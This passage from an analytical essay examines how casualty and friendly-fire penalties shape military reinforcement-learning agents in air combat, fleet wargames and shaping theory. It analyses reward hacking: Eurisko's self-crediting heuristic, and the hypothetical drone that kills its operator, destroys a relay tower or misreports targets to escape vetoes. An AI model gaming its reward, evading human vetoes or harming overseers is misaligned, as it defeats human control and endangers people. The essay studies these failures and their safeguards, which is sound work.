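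|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10w |
| 3 | −3w | −3w − 7w = −10w |
| 10 | −10w | −10w |

In the potential-based version, every policy loses 10w in total, so the penalty can't affect which policy is best. An ordinary casualty penalty leaves out the final deduction, which makes each survivor worth w points at the end of the battle, as in the equations that Taylor reviewed. A penalty meant to make an agent give up some chance of winning to save its units therefore can't be potential-based.

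A penalty that satisfies the theorem can still help an agent learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is, which experience then gradually corrects. The army term in Generals.io worked in roughly this way. It led the agent to treat soldiers as useful early on, while the unshaped agent had to discover their usefulness from wins and losses.

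Whether an agent needs a loss penalty therefore depends on why the losses matter. If units matter only because they help to win, a reward for winning is enough, with enough training. The agent can learn when a castle is worth 45 units. If designers want the agent to save more units than winning requires, more training with the same reward will not teach it to do so. Straka and colleagues report the superhuman agent's win rates but not its casualties.

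### What changes with several learners

When both sides are learning, each side's best policy depends on what the other does, so the theorem applies to Nash equilibria rather than to a single best policy. According to Grześ, Devlin and Kudenko showed that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria when all agents share the same potential. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) independently proved this for agents that each have their own potential, and showed that no other form of shaping offers the same guarantee. A designer could therefore shape Blue's reward and leave Red's alone without changing the game's equilibria, provided the final potential is zero.

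Reward shaping that preserves a game's equilibria can still change which one the agents reach. Grześ discusses a game in which the first player can choose a safe route that earns 9 points, or a risky one that earns 10 if both players then pick matching actions and loses 10 if they don't. Both the safe route and successful coordination are equilibria. While the players are still learning, the risky route has the better expected score only if they match more than 95 percent of the time, so they may well settle for the safe route. A shaping potential that is high at the start of the risky route could encourage them to keep trying it.

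The loss-averse reward in MiniHedgemony has no such guarantee, as Wang and Soatto acknowledge. In the simple model, raising λ from 1 to 2 creates a new equilibrium in which sides that are unequal but fairly close in strength both wait. When λ is 1, the stronger side attacks.

### Writing risk aversion into the reward

Wang and Soatto connect their result to a broader argument that they attribute to *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022). As they summarise it, simply adding risk aversion to a reward tends to make policies too cautious, and in general no rewritten reward leads to the policy that a properly risk-averse objective would choose. Such an objective might judge a policy by its worst 5 percent of episodes instead of its average.

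A test maze from Greenberg and colleagues helps show why. The agent loses a point per step on its way to a target, and a shortcut passes through a zone that has a guard in one episode out of five. The guard's penalty averages 32 points, so the shortcut's average penalty across all episodes is 6.4 points. If the shortcut saved eight steps (an invented figure), it would be the better route on average, even though it occasionally leads to a large loss.

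A designer who wants to prevent those bad episodes could multiply all charges by 1.5. The shortcut's average charge rises to 9.6, and the agent takes the long way round. But the agent now also avoids a risk-free gate that always charges 6 points and saves eight steps, because the 6 becomes 9. The multiplier makes the agent avoid charges in general, when the designer wanted it to avoid only rare, large ones.

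A penalty that rises steeply with the size of the charge would distinguish the two routes, but it wouldn't solve the general problem. A risk-averse objective depends on the outcomes of whole episodes, and the agent's own policy affects which episodes count as the worst. A penalty that suits one policy may therefore be too harsh or too lenient after the agent learns another. In self-play, the right penalty also changes with the opponent's policy.

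Wang and Soatto describe their passive agents as an example of this failure. But they didn't train any agents on a risk-averse objective, so their experiment can't show whether one would have produced careful fighting or the same stand-off.

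## Own losses, friendly fire and luck in air combat agents

Many of the agents described so far commanded several units and could keep fighting after losing some, but an agent in simulated air combat typically flies one aircraft. The casualty weight then sets how much danger the agent accepts for itself, and a separate term is needed for danger to the aircraft flying beside it.

Published reward functions differ widely in how they penalize the loss of an aircraft. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) gives 1,000 points for victory and deducts 1,000 for defeat, with further terms for a good firing position and for an incoming missile. The formula has no term for aircraft lost on the way to victory. *Calculated Moves*, Toubman's (2020) doctoral thesis on training opponents for fighter pilots, describes an agent by Leuenberger and Wiering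 that gained 5 points for each bullet that hit and lost 25 when the enemy destroyed it. Five hits destroyed an aircraft, so the reward for a kill equaled the penalty for being shot down.

The second, by Yao and colleagues, gives 0.7 for a win, a third of that for a draw, up to 0.2 for time spent untracked by radar or missiles, and up to 0.1 for accurate missile fire. An aircraft that hides for the whole encounter and draws scores about 0.43. One that fights in constant danger and never wastes a missile scores 0.8 if it wins. If a defeat scores nothing, fighting scores higher on average only when the chance of winning exceeds 54 percent.

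### Friendly fire and the measure of success

Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of aircraft to dogfight in a two-dimensional simulator. Each pair has one agile aircraft with rockets and one slower aircraft with a longer-range cannon. A cannon shot can destroy whatever is inside a cone ahead of the nose, with a probability of 70 or 85 percent depending on the aircraft, so a teammate in the cone is in danger too. The base reward for fighting is:

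- 1 to 2 points for destroying an enemy, with more for an attack from behind
- −2 for being shot down by an enemy
- −2 for shooting down a teammate
- −5 for leaving the map.

The designers wanted failures to outweigh kills. An agent that destroys one enemy and then dies scores 0 or less, but one that destroys both enemies and then dies scores between 0 and 2. Discounting makes dying for a kill more attractive. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, the penalty for dying ten steps after a kill is only 1.2 points at the moment of the kill, so a kill worth 1.5 points is still a net gain.

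Another part of the kill reward is meant to encourage efficient shooting. However, the printed formula uses the share of ammunition already used, so the reward for the same kill is larger when the agent has used more. If the software follows this formula, it encourages wasteful shooting.

Selmonaj and colleagues compared this reward with two variants. "Friendly punishment" also deducts 2 points from the teammate who gets shot. "Shared fraction" adds half of each teammate's reward to an agent's own. For a pair of agents, A and B, the three versions give these points:

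| Event | Base (A / B) | Friendly punishment (A / B) | Shared fraction (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shoots down B | −2 / 0 | −2 / −2 | −2 / −1 |
| An enemy shoots down B | 0 / −2 | 0 / −2 | −1 / −2 |
| A makes a kill worth 1.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0.75 |

Under the base reward, B receives no penalty when its teammate A destroys it and loses only the chance to earn more later. The friendly punishment gives B a reason to stay out of A's line of fire and doubles the pair's total penalty from 2 points to 4. Sharing multiplies the pair's total for every event by 1.5, so the pair's exchange rates stay the same. For each agent, however, having a teammate killed by the enemy now counts half as much as its own death, instead of not counting at all.

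In 1,000 test battles against scripted opponents, the base reward gave the best results and the shared reward gave the worst. With the friendly punishment, kills, losses and friendly kills all fell slightly, while draws rose noticeably. The paper shows these counts in a chart, and its text gives only the direction of each change. It has no such breakdown for the shared reward. Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that "accepting the risk of friendly fire can still enhance combat performance".

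That conclusion depends on the performance measure. A battle counts as a win if all the enemies are destroyed, a loss if both agents are destroyed, and a draw if each side has a survivor when time runs out. A win in which one agent shot down the other therefore counts the same as a win without losses. Because the measure gives friendly fire a weight of zero, the best policy under it will include any amount of friendly fire that raises the chance of winning. An agent trained with a larger penalty for friendly fire can do better on this measure only if the penalty happens to help it learn.

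The experiment shows that the extra penalty didn't help in that way, and that caution about teammates reduced kills. It can't show that the trade was worth making, because that depends on how many kills the agents gave up for each aircraft they saved. Suppose, with invented figures, that the punished agents made 100 fewer kills over the 1,000 battles but kept 60 more of their own aircraft. They would be the better team for anyone who values a friendly aircraft at more than about 1.7 enemy ones. A draw might also be a good result for a patrol whose job is to keep the enemy away from something.

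The poor result of the shared reward has a different explanation. Under the base reward, both aircraft types earned about 1 point on average in training. With sharing, the agile aircraft earned more and the other earned less. Selmonaj and colleagues suspect a "lazy agent", which collects points for its partner's work. The gap between the aircraft's own contributions was twice the gap between their totals, because each total includes half of what the other aircraft earned. An agent rewarded for its teammate's survival can fly worse because its reward is a less clear signal about its own flying.

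### Survival as the only goal

The same study trained a separate policy to escape. The agent loses points if it is shot down, destroys a teammate or leaves the map, and otherwise scores 0. Selmonaj and colleagues also tried adding 0.1 points for each step spent more than 13 kilometres from the enemy and deducting 0.1 for each step within 6 kilometres. A second variant added speed conditions. Agents trained with only the first three penalties survived longest.

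The paper's explanation is that agents could collect enough bonuses to keep a positive total even after dying. But an agent chooses between options by comparing their scores, so the sign of the total doesn't matter. Dying loses 2 points and ends the bonuses, so a bonus for distance should make survival more valuable. A likelier cause is the map, which is only 30 kilometres across. An agent rewarded for keeping 13 kilometres away has to spend time near the edge, and leaving the map destroys the aircraft. Selmonaj and colleagues did see agents leave the area more often when the bonus also required speed.

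A third policy, the commander, decides when each aircraft fights and when it escapes. It gains 1 point for a kill and loses 1 for a death, with no penalty for friendly fire. The commander thus needs one kill to offset a death, while a pilot in the fighting policy needs one to two. In the best configuration, the commander chose to fight in 87 percent of its decisions, and its team won 64 percent of battles and lost 16 percent. An earlier version of the work, *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat Maneuvering* (2023), lists penalties in the fighting policy for leaving the map and for destroying a teammate, but the penalty for being shot down appears only at the commander's level.

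### Rewarding a good shot that misses

Toubman, Roessingh and colleagues (2015), in *Rewarding Air Combat Behavior in Training Simulations*, found that luck in whether missiles hit misled their learning agents. Two learning jets fought one scripted jet, and the side that scored the first hit won. An agent received no reward if it did everything right but its missile missed, and the full reward if it fired a hopeless shot that happened to hit.

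Their remedy was to reward the missile's *probability of kill*, the chance that it destroys its target. In the 2015 simulator, this chance fell in a straight line from 1 at zero distance flown to 0 at 80 kilometres. During training the missiles did no harm. When a missile reached its target, the simulator calculated its probability of kill, gave the shooter that share of the available reward and let the fight continue. The first missile draws on a full point, and each later one draws on what is left:

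reward for missile n = Pₙ × (1 − rewards already given).

In Toubman's example, a first missile with a 10 percent chance of hitting earns 0.1 and leaves 0.9 for later missiles. A second missile with an 80 percent chance then earns 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If the same team fired both, its total is 0.82, the chance that at least one hits. Enemy missiles also use up the available reward, so a team's total equals its chance of scoring the first hit. A reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else would give the agent the same average. The new reward removes the luck and leaves the goal unchanged, provided the simulator's probabilities are right.

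Toubman and colleagues compared it with that plain win-or-lose reward and with a weighted one, in which the result made up three quarters of the score and the use of time and missiles an eighth each. A win scored more if it was quick and used few missiles. A defeat scored more if the team had held out for a long time and fired many missiles. In the 2015 experiments, the probability reward beat the other two by between 10 and 19.4 percent. The 2020 thesis repeated the comparison with a different missile model and reported these shares of encounters won after training:

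| Reward | Basic opponent | Close-range opponent | Evasive opponent | Mixed tactics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win or lose | 71.5% | 64.5% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 63.5% |
| Weighted | 72.8% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 58.6% | 62.5% |
| Probability of kill | 79.2% | 72.3% | 68.3% | 66.0% | 71.5% |

The probability reward helped most against the opponent that tried to dodge missiles, where a single hit or miss is the least reliable sign of a shot's quality.

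### How the learning rule changes the tolerance for risk

The agents in these experiments learned by *dynamic scripting*. Each agent follows a script of if-then rules drawn from a larger collection, and rules with higher weights are more likely to be chosen. In the thesis, the weights of the rules that contributed change after each encounter by 100 × (r − 0.5), where r is the reward, but never fall by more than 25. Toubman set this limit so that a good rule would survive an occasional unlucky defeat.

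The limit also affects how risky a tactic can be and still gain weight under each reward. Under the win-or-lose reward, a win adds 50 to a rule's weight and a defeat removes 25, so a tactic gains weight on average if it wins more than one encounter in three. Under the probability reward, a tactic with a constant chance of winning gains weight only if that chance is above one in two. A tactic with a 40 percent chance of winning gains an average of 5 per encounter under the first reward and loses 10 under the second. The win-or-lose reward therefore reinforces some tactics that lose more often than they win, which the probability reward discourages.

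The probability reward removed luck from the feedback and also raised the standard a tactic had to meet, and either change could have improved the win rate. A win-or-lose agent trained with a limit of −50 would have the same break-even point as the probability agent, so comparing the two would show how much of the improvement came from removing luck.

The same limit may explain why the weighted reward did no better than the plain one. A defeat under the weighted reward scores at most 0.25, which gives a change of exactly −25. Lower scores would otherwise give a larger reduction, but the limit keeps the change at −25. If the software used the rule as printed, every defeat had the same effect, and the agents learned nothing from the points for holding out longer. The weighting then affected only wins, where a slow victory that used many missiles added as little as 25. Toubman attributes the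 disappointing result to the extra factors for time and missiles but does not separate their effects on wins and defeats.

None of the three rewards gives an agent a reason to value survival for its own sake. In the thesis, a time-out counts as a defeat for the learning team, so returning without a hit scores no better than being shot down once the limit has removed the extra points for lasting longer. Suppose a patient plan wins 40 percent of the time, loses an aircraft 10 percent of the time and otherwise runs out of time, while a rash plan wins 45 percent of the time and otherwise loses an aircraft. The rash plan scores higher under both the win-or-lose reward and the probability reward.

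A designer could change this using the existing formula, which also calculates the enemy's chance of scoring the first hit. If the designer subtracts w times that chance from the team's score, the patient plan scores 0.4 − 0.1w and the rash plan 0.45 − 0.55w. The patient plan is better for any w above about 0.11. The penalty would depend on the risk of being hit, so an agent would lose points for giving the enemy a good shot even if the missile missed.

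This method needs a reliable model of the missile. A missile that flies 40 kilometres has a 50 percent chance of a kill in the 2015 model and is certain to hit in the 2020 model. Because missiles do no harm in training, an agent gets no evidence that a model is too optimistic. For larger forces, averaging out luck also hides the difference between steady and erratic losses, which tail-risk measures depend on.

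### Head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest between AI agents flying simulated F-16s in close combat. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), Heron Systems' agent beat seven other teams' agents and then defeated an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0.

Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), whose Lockheed Martin team lost the final to Heron, report in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* that Heron's agent kept attacking nose to nose at close range. These attacks are on video. Lockheed Martin's agent usually didn't survive the first exchange of fire, and Heron's aircraft often finished with little health left.

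The contest's rules made such attacks attractive. An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever it held the opponent in a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance d between 500 and 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

(3000 − d) / 2500,

so it was greatest at the shortest range. The simulator's own reward counted damage dealt and deducted nothing for damage received. An aircraft won if its opponent's health reached zero first, however little health it had left itself.

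Suppose two aircraft fly toward each other, each at 400 knots and starting with 1 point of health. The gap between them closes from 3,000 to 500 feet in less than two seconds. A perfectly aimed gun would do 0.93 points of damage in that time. An agent that stopped firing at 800 feet would do only 0.72. A few tenths of a second at very short range can therefore decide the fight, and an agent that gives up that time to protect itself is likely to lose.

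Lockheed's agent broke off at about 800 feet. Pope and colleagues suspect it learned to favor position over immediate damage because they had given the aircraft ten times the normal health while training some of its component policies. The agent's inputs also didn't include the opponent's remaining health, so it sometimes let a nearly beaten opponent go.

Their published reward suggests another cause. The points for having the enemy in one's sights shrink rapidly below 1,000 feet, to about 2 percent of their full value at 800 feet, while the penalty for being in the enemy's sights stays at full strength. (The printed formula for this penalty contains two minus signs that cancel, but the text clearly describes a penalty.) For the top-level policy, a head-on exchange at 800 feet gains about 0.1 points per step and loses 5, although the contest's rules let each side do equal damage at that distance.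 The agent therefore had a strong reason to turn away just where Heron's agent was doing the most harm.

At longer range, the same reward valued both sides' shots equally and also encouraged head-on attacks. Two of the three component policies earned points for aiming at the opponent from any direction, and Pope and colleagues write that these policies learned to attack head-on as a result. Of these two, the "aggressive shooter" earned extra points for closer shots, while the "conservative shooter" earned the same points at any range. How much risk is sensible in a dogfight depends partly on how much the opponent takes. The conservative shooter averaged 28 wins against aggressive opponents and 22 against defensive ones, while the aggressive shooter did slightly better against defensive opponents.

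None of these accounts gives Heron's reward function, so we can't tell whether its agent had a low penalty for damage or just aimed well enough to risk head-on exchanges. Justin Mock, a fighter pilot who commented on the event, called its aim "superhuman" and pointed out that it had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot has in a real fight (Aviation Today, 2020). An agent that aims that much better than its opponent can win head-on exchanges even under a fairly high penalty for being hit.

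### Training rules and the X-62A

Potomac Officers Club reports that Mock also said Heron's agent took shots that would not be attempted in training. The article doesn't name the rule that such shots would break. Such shots risk a collision. In the example above, the two aircraft would collide about 0.4 seconds after coming within 500 feet of each other. Pope and colleagues present their agent's caution as an advantage for real flying, where pilots have to protect themselves and can't attack nose to nose in this way.

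Heron's team instead told Sandboxx, in *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, that trust comes from a high rate of mission success. They added that engineers and pilots would have to find compromises. But a success rate from this contest counts a victory with almost no health left as a complete success, so it doesn't measure how much danger the agent would put a pilot in.

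DARPA ran the contest to prepare for a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution. According to Pope and colleagues, that programme ended with live flights of full-size aircraft. The encyclopedia entry *DARPA AlphaDogfight* records 2024 tests of a successor system on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Neither source explains how the engineers made the learned agents follow safety rules, or whether those rules were part of the reward.

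In the contest, flying below 1,000 feet lost the match, and Lockheed's designers added a penalty of up to 4 points per step for flying below about 1,300 feet. They tested 13 versions of their agent in 100 matches against each of three opponents. The agents lost 30 of those 3,900 matches by flying too low, or about one in 130. The version entered in the final never lost this way in its 300 matches.

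Under a penalty of this kind, an agent can sometimes score higher by breaking the rule. In the top-level policy, an agent with the enemy in its sights gains up to 5 points per step, which can exceed the 4-point penalty for being too low. The formula also has no separate penalty for losing the match. An aircraft trapped in front of an enemy gun loses up to 5 points per step until the match ends, so ending it by flying into the altitude limit could improve the aircraft's score. The OpSim unit that could escape its distance penalty by dying had the same incentive. The small number of low-altitude losses suggests that the agents rarely acted on it.

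One such loss in 130 matches is tolerable in a simulated contest but not in an aircraft with a pilot on board. Engineers can instead enforce a rule outside the reward, for example with software that overrides the agent near the limit or a pilot who can take control. Such a safeguard works even when the agent would gain points by breaking the rule.

### The Gripen E flights

The first agent to fly on Saab's Gripen E, a Swedish fighter, had a safeguard of the second type. *Helsing's AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*, from Defence Industry Europe, reports that a safety pilot could take over at any time. Saab (2025) announced three flights with Centaur, an AI agent from the defence company Helsing, beginning on 28 May 2025. Centaur controlled the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and signalled when the pilot should fire. By the third flight, on 3 June, it was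 flying against a Gripen D with a human pilot, according to TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements*. The Swedish defence procurement agency commissioned the tests.

In November 2026 Saab announced it had flown its own agents on the Gripen E. Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agent controlled the aircraft alone in long-range combat scenarios. Saab trains these agents in simulators, where they log millions of flight hours and learn from "continuous evaluation of their actions against defined objectives". It intends them to support a pilot in the cockpit or to fly an unmanned aircraft alongside a piloted one.

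That phrase about objectives is the most detailed description of scoring in any of these announcements. None of them includes a reward function for Centaur or for Saab's own agents, or the number of points an agent loses when its aircraft is destroyed. Saab says in its announcement that it built safety and control into the development process from the start, but doesn't specify whether that means penalties in training, limits outside the reward or both. Research simulators are much more open. *BVR Sim*, for example, can report each component of the reward separately, so a user can see whether an agent earned its score by surviving or by hitting its target.

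The missing figures matter even when a human decides whether to fire. Suppose an agent with one missile can recommend a shot now with a 40 percent chance of a kill, or fly closer and recommend one with an 80 percent chance, at the risk of being shot down first. If a kill earns 1 point and losing the aircraft deducts w, flying closer is better on average only if the risk of being shot down before firing is below 0.4/(0.8 + w). This limit is about 22 percent at w = 1 and about 7 percent at w = 5. A pilot who sees only the recommendation can't tell which limit the agent has learned.

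## The fleet that sank its own ships and the drone that attacked its operator

Two well-known stories describe machines that attack their own side to get a better score. In the first, a computer program won a fleet wargame in the early 1980s by sinking its own damaged ships. The program and its victories were real, but the evidence that it sank its own ships is weak. In the second, a US Air Force drone killed the operator who kept vetoing its targets, but no such drone ever existed, even in a simulator.

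### How Eurisko designed a fleet

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a fleet battle game based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of at most 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules about armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Players make few important decisions during a battle, so the designs largely determine who wins. Lenat had never played the game. He designed his fleet with Eurisko, a program he had written to discover new concepts and rules of thumb in whatever field he described to it.

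Lenat explains the procedure in *EURISKO*. He typed in 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko altered the design, simulated a battle between two versions and looked for differences that might explain the result. It turned these into rules of thumb, such as a preference for smaller ships, and used the ones that held up to guide later changes. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) gives a total of about 10,000 battles. Lenat regularly read the results, deleted bad rules and rewarded good ones, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win.

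Eurisko used heuristic search rather than reinforcement learning, so it trained no policy and received no reward at each step of a battle. It chose a fleet before the fighting began, whereas the agents described earlier choose actions during it. But both methods keep whatever does better on some measure of success. Although Eurisko recorded the state of the winning fleet after each battle, it chose between designs by which one had won. Under that measure, as under a reward with no casualty term, a victory that loses half the fleet counts the same as one that loses no ships.

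### Losing fifty ships to sink twenty

The 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Nearly all the other players brought about twenty ships, each with light armour and one enormous gun. Lenat describes the usual course of a battle:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
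| 4 | 1 | 46 |

One more exchange finished off the opponent. Under a reward of one point for each ship sunk and minus one for each ship lost, this victory would score about −30, so refusing to fight would have scored higher. The battle would break even if the casualty weight were reduced to 0.4, or if winning earned a bonus of 30 points. If each side's losses count as a share of its own force, as in Lee and colleagues' simulator, the same battle scores about +0.48. The share is arguably the fairer measure here, because both sides had the same budget and Eurisko's ships cost about a fifth as much on average.

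The knockout tournament attached no penalty to casualties, because the organisers restored the winner's fleet to full strength after every battle. Without that rule, Eurisko would have entered its next battle with its 46 surviving ships. At the rates of fire in the first exchange, they would have lost to a fresh fleet of twenty, which would have kept about fifteen ships, although a real second opponent would also have had losses from its earlier battle. Designers who train an agent on single battles, with a new force each time, also prevent losses from affecting later battles. An agent that had to carry its losses into the next battle would have a reason to limit them even with no casualty weight.

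Lenat won the final by using another rule. His opponent also had slow, armoured ships, but Lenat had a tiny, agile one that almost nothing could hit. He pointed out that if the battle went badly, he could leave only this ship at the front, withdraw and repair the others, and start again as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

Lenat calls the event a national tournament, but *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's reconstruction, reports three separate US tournaments that year, with no play-off between the winners.

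### The evidence for the self-sinking ships

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Among other things, they banned repairs and made it slower to swap damaged ships for fresh ones. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, writes that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

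That sentence is good evidence that the tactic existed as a design, but it doesn't establish that any ship used it. In his other paper, Lenat describes most of the 1982 fleet as very fast and completely unarmoured, and says that the opponent in the final resigned without firing a shot, so no ship can have sunk itself after taking damage in that battle. Earlier rounds may have been different, but neither paper describes them. Johnson's account of the 1982 victory, based partly on an interview with Lenat, doesn't mention the tactic either, and *Note to Self* reports an unsuccessful search for a list of the 1982 fleet.

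The popular version comes from Gladwell's *How David Beats Goliath* (2009), in which Lenat, more than twenty-five years after the event, presents the self-sinking ships as Eurisko's answer to the new rules. The article also describes the 1981 ships as having no defences, while Lenat's 1983 papers say they were heavily armoured. The later account may have merged the two fleets, which is a reason to trust the earlier papers where the accounts differ.

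Lenat does not explain how the game measured fleet agility. If a fleet was only as agile as its least agile ship, sinking a single damaged ship with an agility of 2 would raise the fleet's agility to 6, the agility of its undamaged ships. An average over the surviving ships would also rise. Losing the weakest unit can improve any minimum or average calculated only from survivors. Counting dead units as zero prevents this.

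If losses carry no penalty, sinking a slow ship is worthwhile whenever it improves the fleet's chance of winning, even slightly. With a casualty weight, the improvement has to be larger, but the tactic can still be worthwhile. If sinking one ship makes the fleet agile enough to save two others, it lowers total casualties, and a heavier weight makes the tactic more attractive. A designer who objected to it would have to change how the simulator treats a slow ship, for example by letting the fleet leave it behind. The ban on repairs may also have encouraged the tactic, since a damaged ship could no longer return to full strength.

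### The drone story and its correction

The second story dates from May 2023, when the Royal Aeronautical Society held a two-day conference in London. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, reported on it for the Society. One speaker was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. In the account he gave, which DroneXL (2023) and Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quote in part, events went as follows:

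1. A drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites.
2. A human operator sometimes told it not to destroy a site it had identified, which denied it the points.
3. The drone killed the operator.
4. Its trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator.
5. The drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send the vetoes.

The Society's report originally called this a "simulated test", in a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied this, telling The War Zone that the service had conducted no such simulations and that Hamilton had described "a hypothetical thought experiment".

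Hamilton then told the Society that he "mis-spoke". According to the correction quoted in PC Gamer's *Rogue simulated AI drone never turned on its masters after all*, the thought experiment came from outside the military and the Air Force had never run it. A longer version in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) adds that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

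The story is not evidence of how trained agents behave, because it involved no reward function, simulator or agent. Hamilton still defended it as an argument, saying that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. Whether he is right depends on how one fills in the details that the story leaves out.

### What the argument assumes

For an agent trained by reinforcement learning to behave like Hamilton's drone, all of the following would have to be true:

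- The vetoes lower its return, so it earns more when nobody can veto.
- The drone may fire if it hears nothing from the operator.
- The simulator represents the operator as something the drone can attack, and the vetoes stop if the attack succeeds.
- Training tries such an attack often enough for the agent to learn that it pays.
- No other term in the reward, such as a penalty for friendly deaths, outweighs the gain.

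The story works only if the drone can attack when the operator is silent. According to the Society's report, the human gave the "final go/no go". If the drone needs a "go" before each shot, killing the operator or destroying the tower ends its chances of scoring. A designer could therefore remove the incentive by requiring approval for each shot, provided the simulator prevents the drone from firing without it.

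An agent learning by trial and error must also attack the operator by chance before it can learn that doing so helps. If an untrained agent does this in one battle out of 1,000, it would do so about 200 times in 212,000 battles, the length of the first OpSim agent's training run. That might be enough to learn from. If the chance is one in ten million, it would probably never happen. Hamilton said that the system "started realizing" the operator was in the way, but an agent can learn to attack the operator without such insight if attacks that happen to silence the operator lead to higher scores. An agent that plans ahead with a model of the battle could find the same strategy without having tried it.

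As for the last condition, the operator's death in the first half of the story is a friendly casualty with a weight of zero. None of the combat agents in the earlier cases attacked a human supervisor, but their simulators generally didn't include one.

### Adding one penalty at a time

An invented example shows why the penalty in the story fails. A drone faces ten missile sites worth 1 point each, and the operator vetoes three of them. Obeying earns 7 points. Destroying all ten sites would earn 10, but the drone would have to use time and weapons to stop the vetoes. This would take away 1 point if it killed the operator, 1.5 if it destroyed the tower, and 2 if it flew behind a ridge that blocks the radio signal.

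| Plan | No penalties | 5 points for killing the operator | Also 5 points for destroying the tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the vetoes | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kill the operator | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Destroy the tower | 8.5 | 8.5 | 3.5 |
| Fly behind the ridge | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each penalty works on the action it names, and the agent moves to the next best way of avoiding the vetoes. More generally, if the vetoes reduce the return by V points, and a given way of avoiding them uses up c points of effort and carries a penalty of P, then it beats obeying whenever

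V − c − P > 0.

To make obedience the best policy, the designer has to make this figure negative for every way the simulator lets the agent avoid vetoes. The penalty needed also depends on the scenario. With forty sites and the same share of vetoes, V rises from 3 to 12, and an agent trained there would gain 6 points by killing the operator despite the 5-point penalty.

The designer can instead reduce V itself. If the drone earns points only for sites the operator has approved, it gains nothing by silencing the operator, whatever method it uses, and separate penalties are no longer needed to prevent that. But the drone then benefits from anything that raises the approval rate. If the operator relies on the drone's own reports, the drone could earn all 10 points by reporting doubtful sites as certain threats. Giving the drone 1 point for each veto it obeys would also remove the incentive to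 silence the operator, but the drone could then earn points by proposing targets it expects the operator to reject.

The Traveller tournaments are a real case of rule-makers closing loopholes one by one. The organisers changed the rules in response to specific features of the 1981 fleet, and Lenat won again with a very different fleet. According to Johnson, the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament, but Eurisko's more general rules of thumb still applied. The organisers then asked Lenat not to compete again. This is a single case, and although Lenat claimed that the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, no full count supports this.

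Repairs of this kind sometimes work. In the Pokémon example from the collection by Dharna and colleagues, raising one threshold was enough. Designers can also discover the next loophole in each round of training while the consequences are still simulated, which is one of the main reasons to use a simulator. The procedure is less reassuring when an agent stops misbehaving only because it hasn't yet found the next loophole.

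Lenat had a similar problem inside Eurisko. One of its rules of thumb quickly reached almost the highest possible value because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent, because Eurisko's rules had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he might add. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the system could not change it, which removed the option to cheat this way, whereas a penalty would have left it available.

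### Would a designer allow it?

An obvious reply to Hamilton's story is that no competent designer would let a drone fire at its own operator. Most simulators restrict what an agent can do, and preventing the weapon from targeting friendly positions would protect both the operator and the tower. A designer could also generate the vetoes at random, without simulating the operator as a physical object, so that the drone would have nothing to attack to stop them.

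This reply is strong against the story as Hamilton told it but weaker as a general assurance, because designers have often failed to foresee what their rules allow. Traveller's designers had analysed their game on a computer and concluded that about twenty huge ships made the best fleet. The Army's researchers did not intend their tanks to cross impassable terrain in OpSim. Realism can also require a designer to include the dangerous option. Selmonaj and colleagues let their simulated aircraft shoot down teammates because a cannon can hit whatever is in front of it. A ban on firing at friendly positions also would not stop the drone from flying behind the ridge.

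If the vetoes were left out of training, the agent would not learn that they reduce its score, so it would have no learned reason to avoid them. But it would also have no practice responding to them. A veto in real use would then have to work without the agent's cooperation, for example through a weapon that cannot fire until a person releases it.

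## What the casualty weight is meant to represent

A casualty weight is a number of points in a simulation, and people have to settle what it measures before they can argue that a weight of 1 is too low. It could measure the cost of replacing a unit, the unit's usefulness to the commander in later fighting, the lives of the people in it, or the size of loss at which a commander would call off the attack. These measures can give very different weights for the same vehicle. A large reconnaissance drone can cost more than a tank but carries nobody, while an old truck that is cheap to replace may be carrying eight soldiers.

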